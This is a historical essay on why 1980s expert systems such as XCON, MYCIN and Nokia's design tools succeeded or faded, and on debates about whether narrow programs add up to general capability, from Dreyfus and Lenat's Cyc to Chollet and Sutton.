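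| SAFEQUAL | rating a contractor's likely safety record | much like a checklist combined with a spreadsheet |
| Hitachi's risk system | warning managers about risks on large projects | possibly not an expert system |

Three of the five diagnosed faults, and none designed anything. The engineering firm Stone & Webster offered the three diagnostic systems to clients over a telephone line, and about 400 clients had the software and passwords to connect.

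The largest group in the chapter was prototypes that ran but still needed testing and correction. BERT, from the University of Reading, analyzed a drawing of a building's brick cladding and suggested better positions for the joints that allow the wall to move. It covered two of the five subjects on which the brick manufacturer advised architects. MASON estimated how long masonry work would take and suggested changes to the crew.

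SACON and HI-RISE, two better-known programs in structural engineering, were also research prototypes. Stanford researchers built SACON in the late 1970s with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. SACON advised engineers on how to analyse a structure with a large, complicated simulation program. HI-RISE, Mary Lou Maher's doctoral project at Carnegie Mellon, proposed and ranked structural systems for the preliminary design of tall buildings. Design offices did not depend on either program, though lists that include them alongside XCON can give that impression.

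### Eight systems at Nokia

Surveys can show how many systems fell out of use, but they give little detail about any one system. Nurminen and colleagues helped build eight expert systems at Nokia between 1986 and 1990, seven of them for engineering, and described what had happened to each by about 2002.

| System | Job | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NICAD | designing boiler plants and similar products | a separate company developed it into a product called Design++ |
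| RFT | designing radio circuits | only the graphical interface survived |
| Nokia Planner | planning projects | another company sold it as Visual Planner; perhaps still in use |
| CabCon | configuring cables | trial use until 1996 |
| DXCON | configuring telephone exchanges | regular use until about 1997 |
| DMG | diagnosing faults in radio links | regular use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | finding information in technical documents | still in use |
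| MATIAS | assessing farm loans for a Finnish bank | perhaps still in use |

Five systems may have lasted, at least in part, for more than a decade. That is a much better record than Gill found, but Nurminen and colleagues chose their most influential and widely used systems, so their survival rate is weak evidence about expert systems in general. The case histories are more useful because they include the reasons particular parts of a system lasted or didn't.

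### Six explanations and what they predict

People have explained the bursts of success, and the short lives of many systems, in at least six ways. If one of them were the main cause, the record should look like this:

| Explanation | Expected record |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge is expensive to collect and update | systems die when their rules fall behind; those with rules already on paper do better |
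| Expert systems are brittle | users give up on systems after absurd mistakes |
| Few tasks are suitable | successes cluster in a few kinds of work, then run out |
| Each system needs a local champion | good systems die when one person leaves |
| Funding and hype come in cycles | systems multiply when money is plentiful and disappear when it stops |
| Successful programs lose the label | programs keep running under other names |

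These explanations overlap. A system whose developer has left, for example, supports the first and the fourth.

### The cost of knowledge

In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message about expert systems he should take back to the United States. The answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Feigenbaum told this story at a meeting of industry pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

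RFT's builders wanted to collect experienced engineers' rules for designing radio circuits and make them available to less experienced colleagues elsewhere. They found it fairly easy to build a prototype but had trouble updating and maintaining the rules. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that if-then rules were the wrong form for engineering knowledge, which is mostly about objects, formulas and numbers. Of the eight systems, only MATIAS used such rules successfully, and it needed a few thousand of them. Most of its knowledge came from existing documents on loan policy, but its rules were hard to maintain too.

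Harmon noticed the same pattern much later. Several companies that had sold expert-system software spent the 1990s looking for a new direction, then turned to "business rules", which banks and government agencies took from their own manuals. Such rules are easy to collect because they are already written down. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had 300 people working on them.

Other evidence suggests that the work of collecting and updating knowledge was usually manageable. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that most British systems took between three person-months and two person-years to build, and that they were far less onerous to maintain than large programs in COBOL, the usual business language. XCON lasted for years even though Digital changed about half of its rules every year.

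The size of a system may explain part of this difference. A simple formula for upkeep is

yearly cost = F + n × c

where F is the cost of keeping somebody who knows how to change the system, n is the number of rule changes in a year and c is the cost of each change. Suppose F is $30,000, c is $200 and half the rules change every year (the dollar figures are invented). A system with 40 rules costs $34,000 a year, or $850 per rule. A system with 6,200 rules costs $650,000, or about $105 per rule. The comparison flatters the large system a little, because each change gets harder as rules accumulate. A reader's comment at Software Memories recalls that new rules would often send an early version of XCON into an endless loop, which took hours to fix.

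A company with one small system may therefore reasonably decide not to keep anyone who can change it, even if the system works. Most working systems were small, so this probably explains a good share of Gill's losses, including some with managerial causes.

### Brittleness

CabCon was supposed to configure cables, but its rules couldn't produce as many kinds as Nokia needed. The program also had no graphical interface, which made its proposals clumsy to correct by hand, though engineers might have tolerated either fault alone.

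The same reader at Software Memories describes a more dramatic example from the mid-1990s, when expert systems for diagnosing faults in computer networks gave completely absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their knowledge. The reader, who worked for a company with a rival product, adds that the best of these systems could handle only a couple of changes per second, orders of magnitude too slow for a real network.

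Gill's finding that technical failure was not a major cause does not rule out brittleness as an explanation. A catalogue of commercial applications would leave out most systems that were too brittle to get past the prototype stage, so brittleness could have stopped hundreds of projects without appearing in Gill's results.

Nokia's developers also found a way to cope with this problem. Seven of their eight systems helped experts rather than replacing them, so an engineer could reject a bad proposal. In their experience, a system that roughly covered a wide range of work saved experts more time than one that did a small part of it very well. A new technology could also move the work outside a narrow system's range, while a broad system would probably still cover some of it. This approach gives up much of what people had hoped for, because the company still needs its experts.

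### How many tasks were suitable

The ideal task for an expert system has clear limits, changes little, is worth a lot of money and has results that are easy to score. The known successes cluster in a few areas. Software Memories lists credit decisions, airline scheduling and equipment maintenance, and describes many of the applications as forms of diagnosis. Stone & Webster's three programs fit this pattern. Among design tasks, expert systems succeeded far more often at configuration than at invention.

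But the eight Nokia systems contradict two parts of this description, because none had a stable environment or a single goal. The rules for telephone exchanges changed frequently, yet DXCON configured several hundred deliveries and stopped only when the business declined. Nurminen and colleagues warn that optimising one measure tends to produce plans that don't work in practice. A tower layout that ignores bad ground, for example, might fail. All eight systems did have highly repetitive work, which makes a program worth maintaining and gives its developers plenty of feedback.

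Easy scoring may better explain which successes people know about than which systems succeeded. A program that produces a cheaper tower layout or a faster adder gives its builders a number to publish. A program that helps an engineer find the right document may be just as useful, but nobody can show that it beat a human.

Accounts differ on whether the suitable tasks ran out. At the 2018 meeting, Harmon argued that companies had never really wanted several expert systems each, and that no such demand had appeared in the decades since. Several pioneers disagreed. Lenat thought the tools had been too hard to use, and said customers turned off the advanced features before trying them. Feigenbaum said the companies had been "selling reasoning, not answers". D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins believed almost every company had a great many suitable small tasks.

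Programs for tower spotting existed in the early 1960s, but some designers apparently still did it by hand in the 1990s. This suggests that a suitable task can still be done by hand long after programs for it exist, so a shortage of tasks probably did not end the boom. Improvements in computing may better explain when the successes began. Westinghouse automated whole designs once its computers could hold the full procedure, and the Butler Cox Foundation linked the change between 1983 and 1987 to cheaper, more powerful hardware and better software.

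### When the champion leaves

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes an expert system at Mary Kay Cosmetics that did almost everything its users could have wanted. A team from marketing, chemistry, engineering and other departments used to choose the packaging for each new product. This took at least six weeks of meetings, and mistakes were expensive because a product can discolour in the wrong container or leak through it.

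Graduate students at the University of North Texas built a prototype of the packaging system as a class project, then a production version for $11,000. One member of the packaging team had expected the system to need about 500 rules, but it needed just over 40. It saved about four weeks per decision, and nobody reported a packaging flaw in any product designed with it. The team came to meet only to approve the program's choice of package.

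Then the director of package design, who had supported the project and ran the program himself, left the company, and nobody replaced him as the program's champion. The team found that it needed new rules, but the company had trained no one to write them, had not kept in touch with the university or the software supplier, and had barely involved its own computer department. The team went back to its old meetings.

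This is what the champion explanation predicts, but it is only one case. Vedder and colleagues also had some reason to blame management, because students at their own university had built the system. The missing rules support the upkeep explanation too. A champion could have paid for a few days of a programmer's time, but a system that needed no new rules might have survived without a champion.

Studies of multiple systems differ on whether management support matters. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, which found no evidence that success depended on it. A comparison of three successes and three failures at other companies found that management support did matter. Most of DuPont's systems were very small and had a single developer, so they may not have needed any other advocate.

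Losing a champion can explain why a particular system died, but not why so many systems appeared and disappeared at about the same time. People leave companies every year, so for many systems to lose their champions together, something else has to change, such as how highly companies regard the technology.

### Money and hype

Government funding for AI research fell and then rose within a decade. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding shrank. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and the United States with the Strategic Computing Program, on which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent roughly $1 billion over the following decade.

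D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins recall that after the Japanese announcement, scientists whose subject had been a backwater quickly became famous and well funded. Businesspeople asked for their views, and some of the scientists spoke as if their long-term goals were close. INPUT (1985), a market-research firm, repeated Ada Lovelace's remark that people first overrate and then undervalue inventions like Charles Babbage's computing engine. The firm was certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle, but unsure what stage they had reached.

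Defence money also misled the companies that sold the technology. Many early tools ran on workstations built for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. Fritz Kunze, who founded a Lisp company, told another session of the Computer History Museum meeting that the US government had pressed defence contractors to buy these machines, at about $100,000 each. Brad Allen, formerly of the vendor Inference, remembered selling $1 million of software a month as soon as the product shipped. But the buyers were early adopters, and many decided after trying the software that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

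Customers then moved to cheaper general-purpose computers, and the makers of Lisp machines declined from about 1987. Sales of tools for building expert systems still grew, which suggests that expert systems didn't depend on Lisp machines. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that American sales of these tools rose from $67.5 million in 1988 to $80.5 million in 1989, and that income from mainframe tools doubled to $22 million. These estimates are rough, and Cutter's figures for medium-sized tools don't quite agree, but they all show growth.

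The crash was less sudden than participants remember. Kunze thought Symbolics, the main maker of Lisp machines, had gone out of business in 1987. But the newsletter described it as profitable at the beginning of 1990, though it was turning from hardware to software.

Expectations were still too high. The newsletter had forecast that vendors would sell 7,000 medium-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but it estimated that they sold about 4,500 and 237. It nevertheless announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. In 1995, Gill wrote that a market once forecast at $4 billion had turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

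The decline of Lisp machines could also put a working system out of use. RFT never spread widely at Nokia, partly because it was written in Lisp and needed an expensive workstation. NICAD began on a Symbolics machine and survived after its developers rewrote it for ordinary computers. A company without the money or staff for such a rewrite would have lost its system when the old machine wore out, even if every rule was still correct.

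Funding and hype probably explain the burst of the 1980s better than anything else, especially the number of vendors, projects and papers. They explain much less about when programs first succeeded. The Leeds team finished its trial before Lighthill reported, and R1 was in regular use before the Fifth Generation project began. Westinghouse and the first tower-spotting programs didn't depend on enthusiasm for expert systems.

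A vendor's failure is also poor evidence that its customers' systems had failed. Peter Friedland, formerly of the vendor IntelliCorp, pointed out at the 2018 meeting that few venture-backed companies keep the same name and business for ten years. Some of the public money may have paid off, too. Brian McCune, whose company built systems for the military, recalled officials discussing in 1989 whether to end DARPA's AI funding. He said they kept it because a single logistics application had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. McCune gave no calculation, and anyone defending a budget has a reason to quote such a figure.

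### Successes under other names

Harmon also predicted in his newsletter in 1990 that the term "expert systems" would be replaced by "knowledge-based systems" within the year. Vendors did drop the term, though later than he expected. When they moved into business rules, they kept much of the technology, including the inference engine. At the 2018 meeting, the pioneers also counted the tax program TurboTax, fraud checks on credit cards, and scheduling for Hong Kong's railways among the field's descendants.

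This argument can be applied too broadly, because almost any useful program that contains some expertise could count as a hidden success. Bobrow and colleagues had already met this problem with their payroll program. Simon's claim that Westinghouse had expert systems in the 1950s applies the term to programs that were never called expert systems. A better test is to follow a particular system and see which parts survive.

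NICAD passes this test. Its approach continued in Design++, where each component of a plant has rules for calculating its dimensions from those of other components. RFT mostly fails, since its graphical interface survived but its design knowledge didn't. Nokia Planner is somewhere in between. It could schedule tasks automatically, but users preferred to move the tasks themselves, and the product that survived was useful mainly for drawing and changing plans. Nurminen and colleagues thought that graphical interfaces were among the most valuable lasting results of the 1980s boom, although they weren't what the companies had paid for.

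Gill traced individual systems, whatever they were called, so renaming can't account for most of the losses. A few owners may have reported a system as abandoned when its rules had moved into a larger program. Renaming better explains why the public heard so little about expert systems after 1990, when hundreds may still have been running.

### The comparison with today

In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. This measures something different from Gill's one-third figure, although the numbers are close. Gill tracked systems already in commercial use to see whether they lasted, while McKinsey asked companies about profit. The other 63 percent would include companies that abandoned AI, never tried it, or use it every day without a visible effect on profit.

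The comparison is more useful for the reasons behind the numbers than for the numbers themselves. A tool can work well without adding much to a company's profit. Mary Kay's program saved weeks of meetings, but the savings would have been hard to see in the company's accounts. If all the firms in an industry adopt the same tool, competition may also force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. Managers still change jobs and priorities, and somebody still has to keep a company's own information correct. A modern system that configures computers from an outdated parts list will make some of the same mistakes as XCON.

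The comparison fails most clearly on the cost of acquiring knowledge. A knowledge engineer had to interview specialists and write their rules one at a time, while today's models learn from enormous amounts of text before any customer uses them. The developer pays for most of that training, and the customer can switch to a better model without rewriting anything. If someone at Mary Kay had noticed the problem and asked, a current model could probably have added the rules the company needed in minutes.

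One model can also do many jobs, so a company doesn't need a separate program and a separate champion for each. A company that stops using a model for packaging can keep using it for contracts. This makes a survey like Gill's harder to repeat, because the end of one use no longer means the end of the system. Somebody could still list specific uses of AI at several companies in 2026, this time including the failures, and telephone the same companies in 2031.

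## Arguments about narrow success and general capability

The program at Mary Kay could choose packaging and nothing else. Many researchers nevertheless saw narrow programs as steps towards general capability. Few of them spelled out the reasoning in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People need intelligence to do a certain job, such as configuring a computer.
2. A machine does the job as well as people do.
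3. So the machine has some of the intelligence that people use for the job.
4. Machines will do more and more of these jobs, and their abilities will add up to general capability.

There is good evidence that machines match people at some jobs, but each job has to be checked separately. For example, NASA's evolved antenna was far more efficient than the contractor's. The two conclusions people drew from such successes are much more doubtful.

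### The same result by different means

Most people have to think hard to multiply 4,817 by 392. A pocket calculator does it at once, but hardly anyone concludes that the calculator has some human intelligence. Its method works only for arithmetic, while a person uses memory and concentration that serve many other purposes. A machine that gets the same results as a person would be shown to share that person's intelligence only if there were no other way to get those results.

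In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) showed how MYCIN differed from a doctor. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss first. The specialists behind MYCIN would have known this, but their rules covered only the choice of drugs.

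McCarthy also pointed out that a rule stores a fact for a single use. People who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one they have heard, or to work out that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A rule-based program would need a separate rule for each purpose. MYCIN's rules led from findings to treatments, so it couldn't tell a doctor what might happen if a patient took penicillin, although the people who wrote the rules had considered this.

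One objection to the cholera example is that MYCIN's user was a doctor, who would know that cholera patients need fluids. McCarthy (1983) accepted this when answering questions about a draft of the same lecture. He said that MYCIN and chess programs did useful things without common sense, and that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed any. The cholera example shows that MYCIN could match specialists' prescriptions without much of what the specialists understood, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was useless.

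Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, questioned whether tasks that people find hard need much intelligence. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but couldn't see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both extremely well without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow and clumsy at it, which makes it seem harder than it is.

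Moravec later estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so he put its power at roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. The VAX-11/780, the computer that R1 first configured, ran about a million, a hundred-millionth of the brain's power by this estimate. Yet a similar machine could run a program that did a technical editor's job. Scaling by weight is crude, but even if Moravec was wrong by a factor of 1,000, configuring computers needed only a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power.

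The contrast between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines may be less general than it looks. Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as sorting a short list, or hard for both, such as forecasting share prices, so the surprising cases get most of the attention. Moravec also expected faster computers to master seeing and moving within decades. His argument is a good reason not to measure a machine's progress by how hard a task is for people, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop.

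### Whether experts follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, who worked there on operations research, thought that knowledge engineers had misunderstood expertise. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, divide the learning of a skill into five stages. Their main example is driving:

| Stage | What the driver does |
| --- | --- |
| Novice | shifts into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 miles an hour |
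| Advanced beginner | also listens to whether the engine is racing or straining |
| Competent | works out whether a curve calls for braking, and feels responsible for the result |
| Proficient | senses at once that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do |
| Expert | slows down without deciding to |

On this account, experts respond to a situation by its resemblance to some of the thousands they have met before. If a knowledge engineer asks experts for their rules, they can only recall the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. A program with those rules can beat a beginner, since it is fast and forgets nothing, but it will be "at best competent".

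Stuart Dreyfus tested part of this idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and he still more than held his own. This is fair evidence that he didn't need conscious calculation to play well, but his brain may still have followed unconscious rules that didn't compete with the adding.

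Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984), in *Mindless Machines*, predicted that no program using experts' rules would ever surpass those experts. They cited a test of Internist-I, a program for general medical diagnosis, on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. The program missed 18, a team of hospital clinicians missed 15 and a committee of experts missed 8. The committee clearly did better than the program, but a committee is harder to beat than a single doctor, and the program missed only three more diagnoses than the clinicians.

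The article doesn't mention the blinded test, published five years earlier, in which MYCIN narrowly outscored Stanford's specialists. That lead was too small to refute the prediction, but it makes "never" look too strong. Developers could also get around the limit by pooling several experts' tricks in one program, as Digital did with SID.

R1's history supports the Dreyfuses on a different point, because Digital's experts couldn't list the exceptions to their own rules. Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck had met the same problem and complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". By one count, XCON grew to just over 10,000 rules, and Digital still found it worth having.

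Neural networks, which learn from examples, fit the brothers' account of expertise much better than written rules do. But in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) doubted that networks would generalise as people do. They retold a legend about an army network trained to detect tanks hidden among trees. It failed on new photographs because all the training pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day, and it had learned to detect shadows. Two networks can also agree on every training example and differ on the next case, just as the sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or 7, if the steps grow by one.

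The brothers concluded that a network would need the size and structure of a human brain, and a human upbringing, to share our sense of what is similar. This was too strict, since networks have become very good at chess, Go and language without meeting those conditions, though they still sometimes learn the wrong pattern. The argument against written rules has held up better than the one against machine expertise.

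Other critics thought Hubert Dreyfus had drawn the limits of computers in the wrong place. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his argument that a computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots have since learned to play. Collins, in *Embedded or embodied?*, accepted many of Dreyfus's arguments and predictions, but objected to the sharp line he drew between the formal knowledge of computers and the informal knowledge of society. Engineering needs both kinds of knowledge, since a designer can calculate the clearance under a power line with a formula but may have to rely on informal knowledge to judge which ground to avoid.

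### Where a program's power comes from

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its inference method. This was a change from the field's earlier search for a few powerful general methods. In a later paper, Feigenbaum and Lenat called this view the knowledge principle.

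His best-known evidence came from DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, give the number of possible structures for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, as DENDRAL used more kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
| --- | --- |
| limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
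| how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| rules for reading the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

With only one structure left, a cleverer search method couldn't help. But the table makes the rules look slightly more effective than they were. Nuclear magnetic resonance is a second measurement of the same sample, so the last row reflects new data as well as new knowledge. The step in that row cut the number of structures by a factor of about a million, while the three before it together cut it by a factor of only 40.

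PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, tests the principle more directly. Its builders used 100 cases to draw 55 rules from a lung specialist, and gave these rules to MYCIN's inference engine. They then tried the program on 150 new cases. PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert's in about 90 to 100 percent of these cases, depending on the disease and on how close a match the builders required. The same inference engine had become competent in a different field because it had different knowledge.

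This result supports the knowledge principle but makes it look harder to reach general capability by accumulating narrow systems. PUFF gained nothing from MYCIN's knowledge of infections. Feigenbaum had noticed the same limit in people, and quoted an earlier paper of his that describes the transfer of expertise between specialties as slight and a chess master as unlikely to be an expert in algebra. If expertise consists mostly of specialist knowledge, even a hundred expert systems would not include one that could do a job outside their specialties.

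### Why expert systems didn't add up

Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed that separate expert systems wouldn't combine into anything general. They thought a narrow job typically needs only 50 to 1,000 rules for competence, and about as many again to get most of the way to full expertise. The job is manageable because its specialists simplify everything outside it. A program that schedules machines in a factory doesn't need to include the fact that a milling machine stands on a solid slab. But if somebody drills a hole through the slab, the program can't work out, as a person can, that large parts are still safe to mill while small ones might fall through.

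Each program also simplified the world differently. R1 at first modeled every computer as standing in an endlessly long room, while VT used the real dimensions of a building. Together, the two programs could have chosen the computers and elevators for a new Digital office, but neither would have detected that a computer cabinet was too big for the elevator.

People could write extra rules to connect each pair of programs, but 100 programs make 4,950 pairs. If all the programs drew on one store of general knowledge about objects, sizes and so on, they would need only 100 connections. This is one way to see why Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that joining many expert systems would require most of the knowledge that people share.

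Their wider claim, the breadth hypothesis, is that people fall back on more general knowledge, or on an analogy with something else they know, when their specialist knowledge runs out. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit might use general electronics, look for a "leak" as in a water pipe, or switch it off and on again. An expert system has nothing to fall back on, so a program for skin diseases might conclude that an old car with reddish spots has measles.

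### The bet on Cyc

Lenat thought EURISKO had stopped making discoveries because it knew too little to begin with. He began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply the missing knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning and language understanding had been hard to scale up because the programs lacked a large base of real-world knowledge, a view EURISKO's results had led Lenat to adopt.

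Cyc's staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what the author assumed readers already knew, which interested them more than the stated facts. For instance, if people use up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must be worth less than the metal.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated the size of the job in several ways. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, with 30 frames each (a frame is a record about one concept), comes to 900,000 frames. Marvin Minsky of MIT had suggested that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, which comes to 800,000 over about 200,000 hours. They therefore bet that fewer than a million frames would greatly improve performance. They expected the work to take about 200 person-years over a decade, costing about $50 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, that allows 24 minutes per frame for a million frames. After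 that, they expected Cyc to learn faster by reading, and eventually by making its own discoveries.

McCarthy thought that data entry was the wrong thing to count. He had said in 1983 that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years, because it needed concepts that nobody yet had. For example, there was no convenient way to represent two processes happening at once, such as an antibiotic killing cholera bacteria while the patient loses fluids, and a million frames wouldn't help if none of them could express this.

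Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that researchers already understood reasoning well enough, but that knowledge was in short supply. When the staff met something they couldn't represent, they would add a way to represent it. They had already had to do a lot of work on time, space and belief for the encyclopedia. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered the evidence for the knowledge principle overwhelming, but the evidence that the whole programme could be finished by 2000 only suggestive.

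Cyc took far longer than they had hoped. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project gives rough totals:

| | Forecast in 1987 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | about 10 years of hand-coding | nearly 40 years, up to Lenat's death in 2023 |
| Work | 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | about $200 million |
| Size | under 1 million frames | about 30 million assertions |

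The sizes aren't directly comparable, because one frame can contain many assertions. If a frame holds 30 assertions, Cyc reached almost exactly the size that Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind. The bigger disappointment is that learning by reading never replaced writing knowledge by hand.

Cyc had some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help medical researchers find suitable patients for their studies. But Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who shared Lenat's interest in common sense, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Cyc lacked knowledge, as Lenat might have said, or lacked the right concepts, as McCarthy would have expected. Supporters can always argue that Cyc needs more facts, but after ten times the planned work, Lenat and Feigenbaum's original bet appears to have failed. In his last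 paper, written with Marcus in 2023, Lenat gave Cyc a more modest role alongside language models, where it might help make their reasoning more trustworthy.

### First steps and later ones

Hubert Dreyfus argued that forecasts like this commit the "first-step fallacy", an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success is the first step on a path that will reach the goal. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

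The objection is sound, but it only removes a reason for optimism. It doesn't show that an obstacle lies ahead, and some early successes do lead to further progress. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history of the field as roughly correct but incomplete, because it left out his own programme on common sense, which had seemed difficult to him from the start in 1958. Slow progress therefore did not prove everyone in the field wrong.

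The success of a first program doesn't show whether abilities overlap, so that each job a machine masters makes the next one easier, or whether every job needs its own separate knowledge. The program could succeed in either case. The tenth program would be better evidence, because it should take much less work than the first if abilities overlap.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early ideas about nanotechnology, separated "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with people. He expected design software to take over more and more of an engineer's work until engineering was largely automatic. The software wouldn't ever need to converse like a human, because calculation and experiment can show whether a bridge will stand. He cited EURISKO's results as evidence that programs could already contribute new designs.

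Some engineering fits this forecast well. NASA's antenna program and Google's chip-layout program worked without conversation, but people had already chosen the goals and put them into numbers. Automating the whole job also requires finding out what people want, usually through conversation. R1, for example, completed orders that some customers had left incomplete on purpose.

Events also happened in a different order than Drexler expected. The first programs with wide abilities learned from human writing, and they could hold a conversation before they could do much engineering. In 2019 Drexler described a broader kind of accumulation, in which many specialised AI services, including some that develop new services, together provide general capability, though no single system has all of it. The objection about joining expert systems applies less to this account, because the services could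 help build the missing connections. The account still depends on somebody being able to build a service that is good at building others.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Intelligence, in his definition, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but its core is

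efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

with the result weighted by the skill achieved and averaged over many tasks.

Suppose an elevator company has two design programs. Program A has 1,000 rules about elevators and gets 95 percent of its designs right. Program B starts with no rules, studies 20 finished designs and gets 80 percent right. The company then starts making forklift trucks. Program A can't design them until somebody writes another 1,000 rules, while Program B studies 20 truck designs and again gets 80 percent right. Program A is the better elevator designer, but Program B is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

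Expert systems became quicker to build mostly because people got better at building them. PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, took less than 20 person-weeks of a knowledge engineer's time, far less than MYCIN. MYCIN's builders had learned how to build such programs and reused their own software, but MYCIN itself had learned nothing that made lung function tests easier to interpret. The drop in development time therefore doesn't show that the programs were accumulating capability.

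Chollet's definition has problems too. A company that needs elevators will sensibly prefer Program A, and a system that somehow had every useful skill would be extremely valuable however inefficiently it had acquired them. Built-in knowledge is also hard to measure, especially in people, whose brains contain the results of a very long evolution. Chollet tried to address this by designing puzzles that assume only basic ideas that small children already have, such as objects and counting. Even if his definition isn't the only reasonable one, the distinction is useful here because we can infer almost nothing from an expert system's score on its own task about how much work the next task will take.

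### Computation instead of written knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that broad knowledge would have to be written by hand at first. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually overtake methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In his account, building in this knowledge helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough then comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

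Lenat and Feigenbaum argued against relying on speed. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a simple program has to do about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. Doing that in the same time requires doubling the computer's speed about five times. They thought knowledge could slow this growth, while a faster machine only postpones the difficulty. But they made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, where a large enough increase in speed might be enough. Something close to this happened in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching an enormous number of positions.

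Their view of learning has held up less well. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes they thought would not come true. Large networks trained on huge amounts of text have since acquired far more common sense than Cyc's staff wrote down.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work rather than disappeared. In an image-recognition network, for example, a unit connected to every point of a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 connection strengths to learn. Designers instead apply one small filter across the whole image, which leaves only 25 strengths if the filter covers 5 by 5 points. They can do this because they know that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. People also collected and labelled the training images.

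Sutton could reply that this is very general knowledge, and that it helps the network use its computing power well. The disagreement is then about how much knowledge to build in, and his essay gives no exact limit. It also gives no date for "eventually", which makes his claim hard to test. For example, Cadence's tool beat AlphaChip on the BlackParrot processor even though AlphaChip used much more computing, but a supporter of Sutton can say that AlphaChip needs more time. Digital couldn't wait in 1979 because it had orders to fill, and hand-written rules were probably its best choice.

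Feigenbaum's principle also survives in part, because a language model needs a vast amount of knowledge. But it gets most of that knowledge from things that people wrote, so he and Lenat were wrong that people would have to enter so much of it by hand.

### Which steps survive

People need intelligence to configure a computer or choose an antibiotic, and machines have matched them at some jobs of this kind. These arguments are consistent with both claims.

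Matching human results on a task doesn't necessarily mean that a machine shares human intelligence. A particular machine might, but the evidence has to come from changing the task. Someone could ask a program that chooses antibiotics what will happen to the patient, or tell it about a disease that appeared after it was built. MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" for any bacterium that wasn't in its knowledge base.

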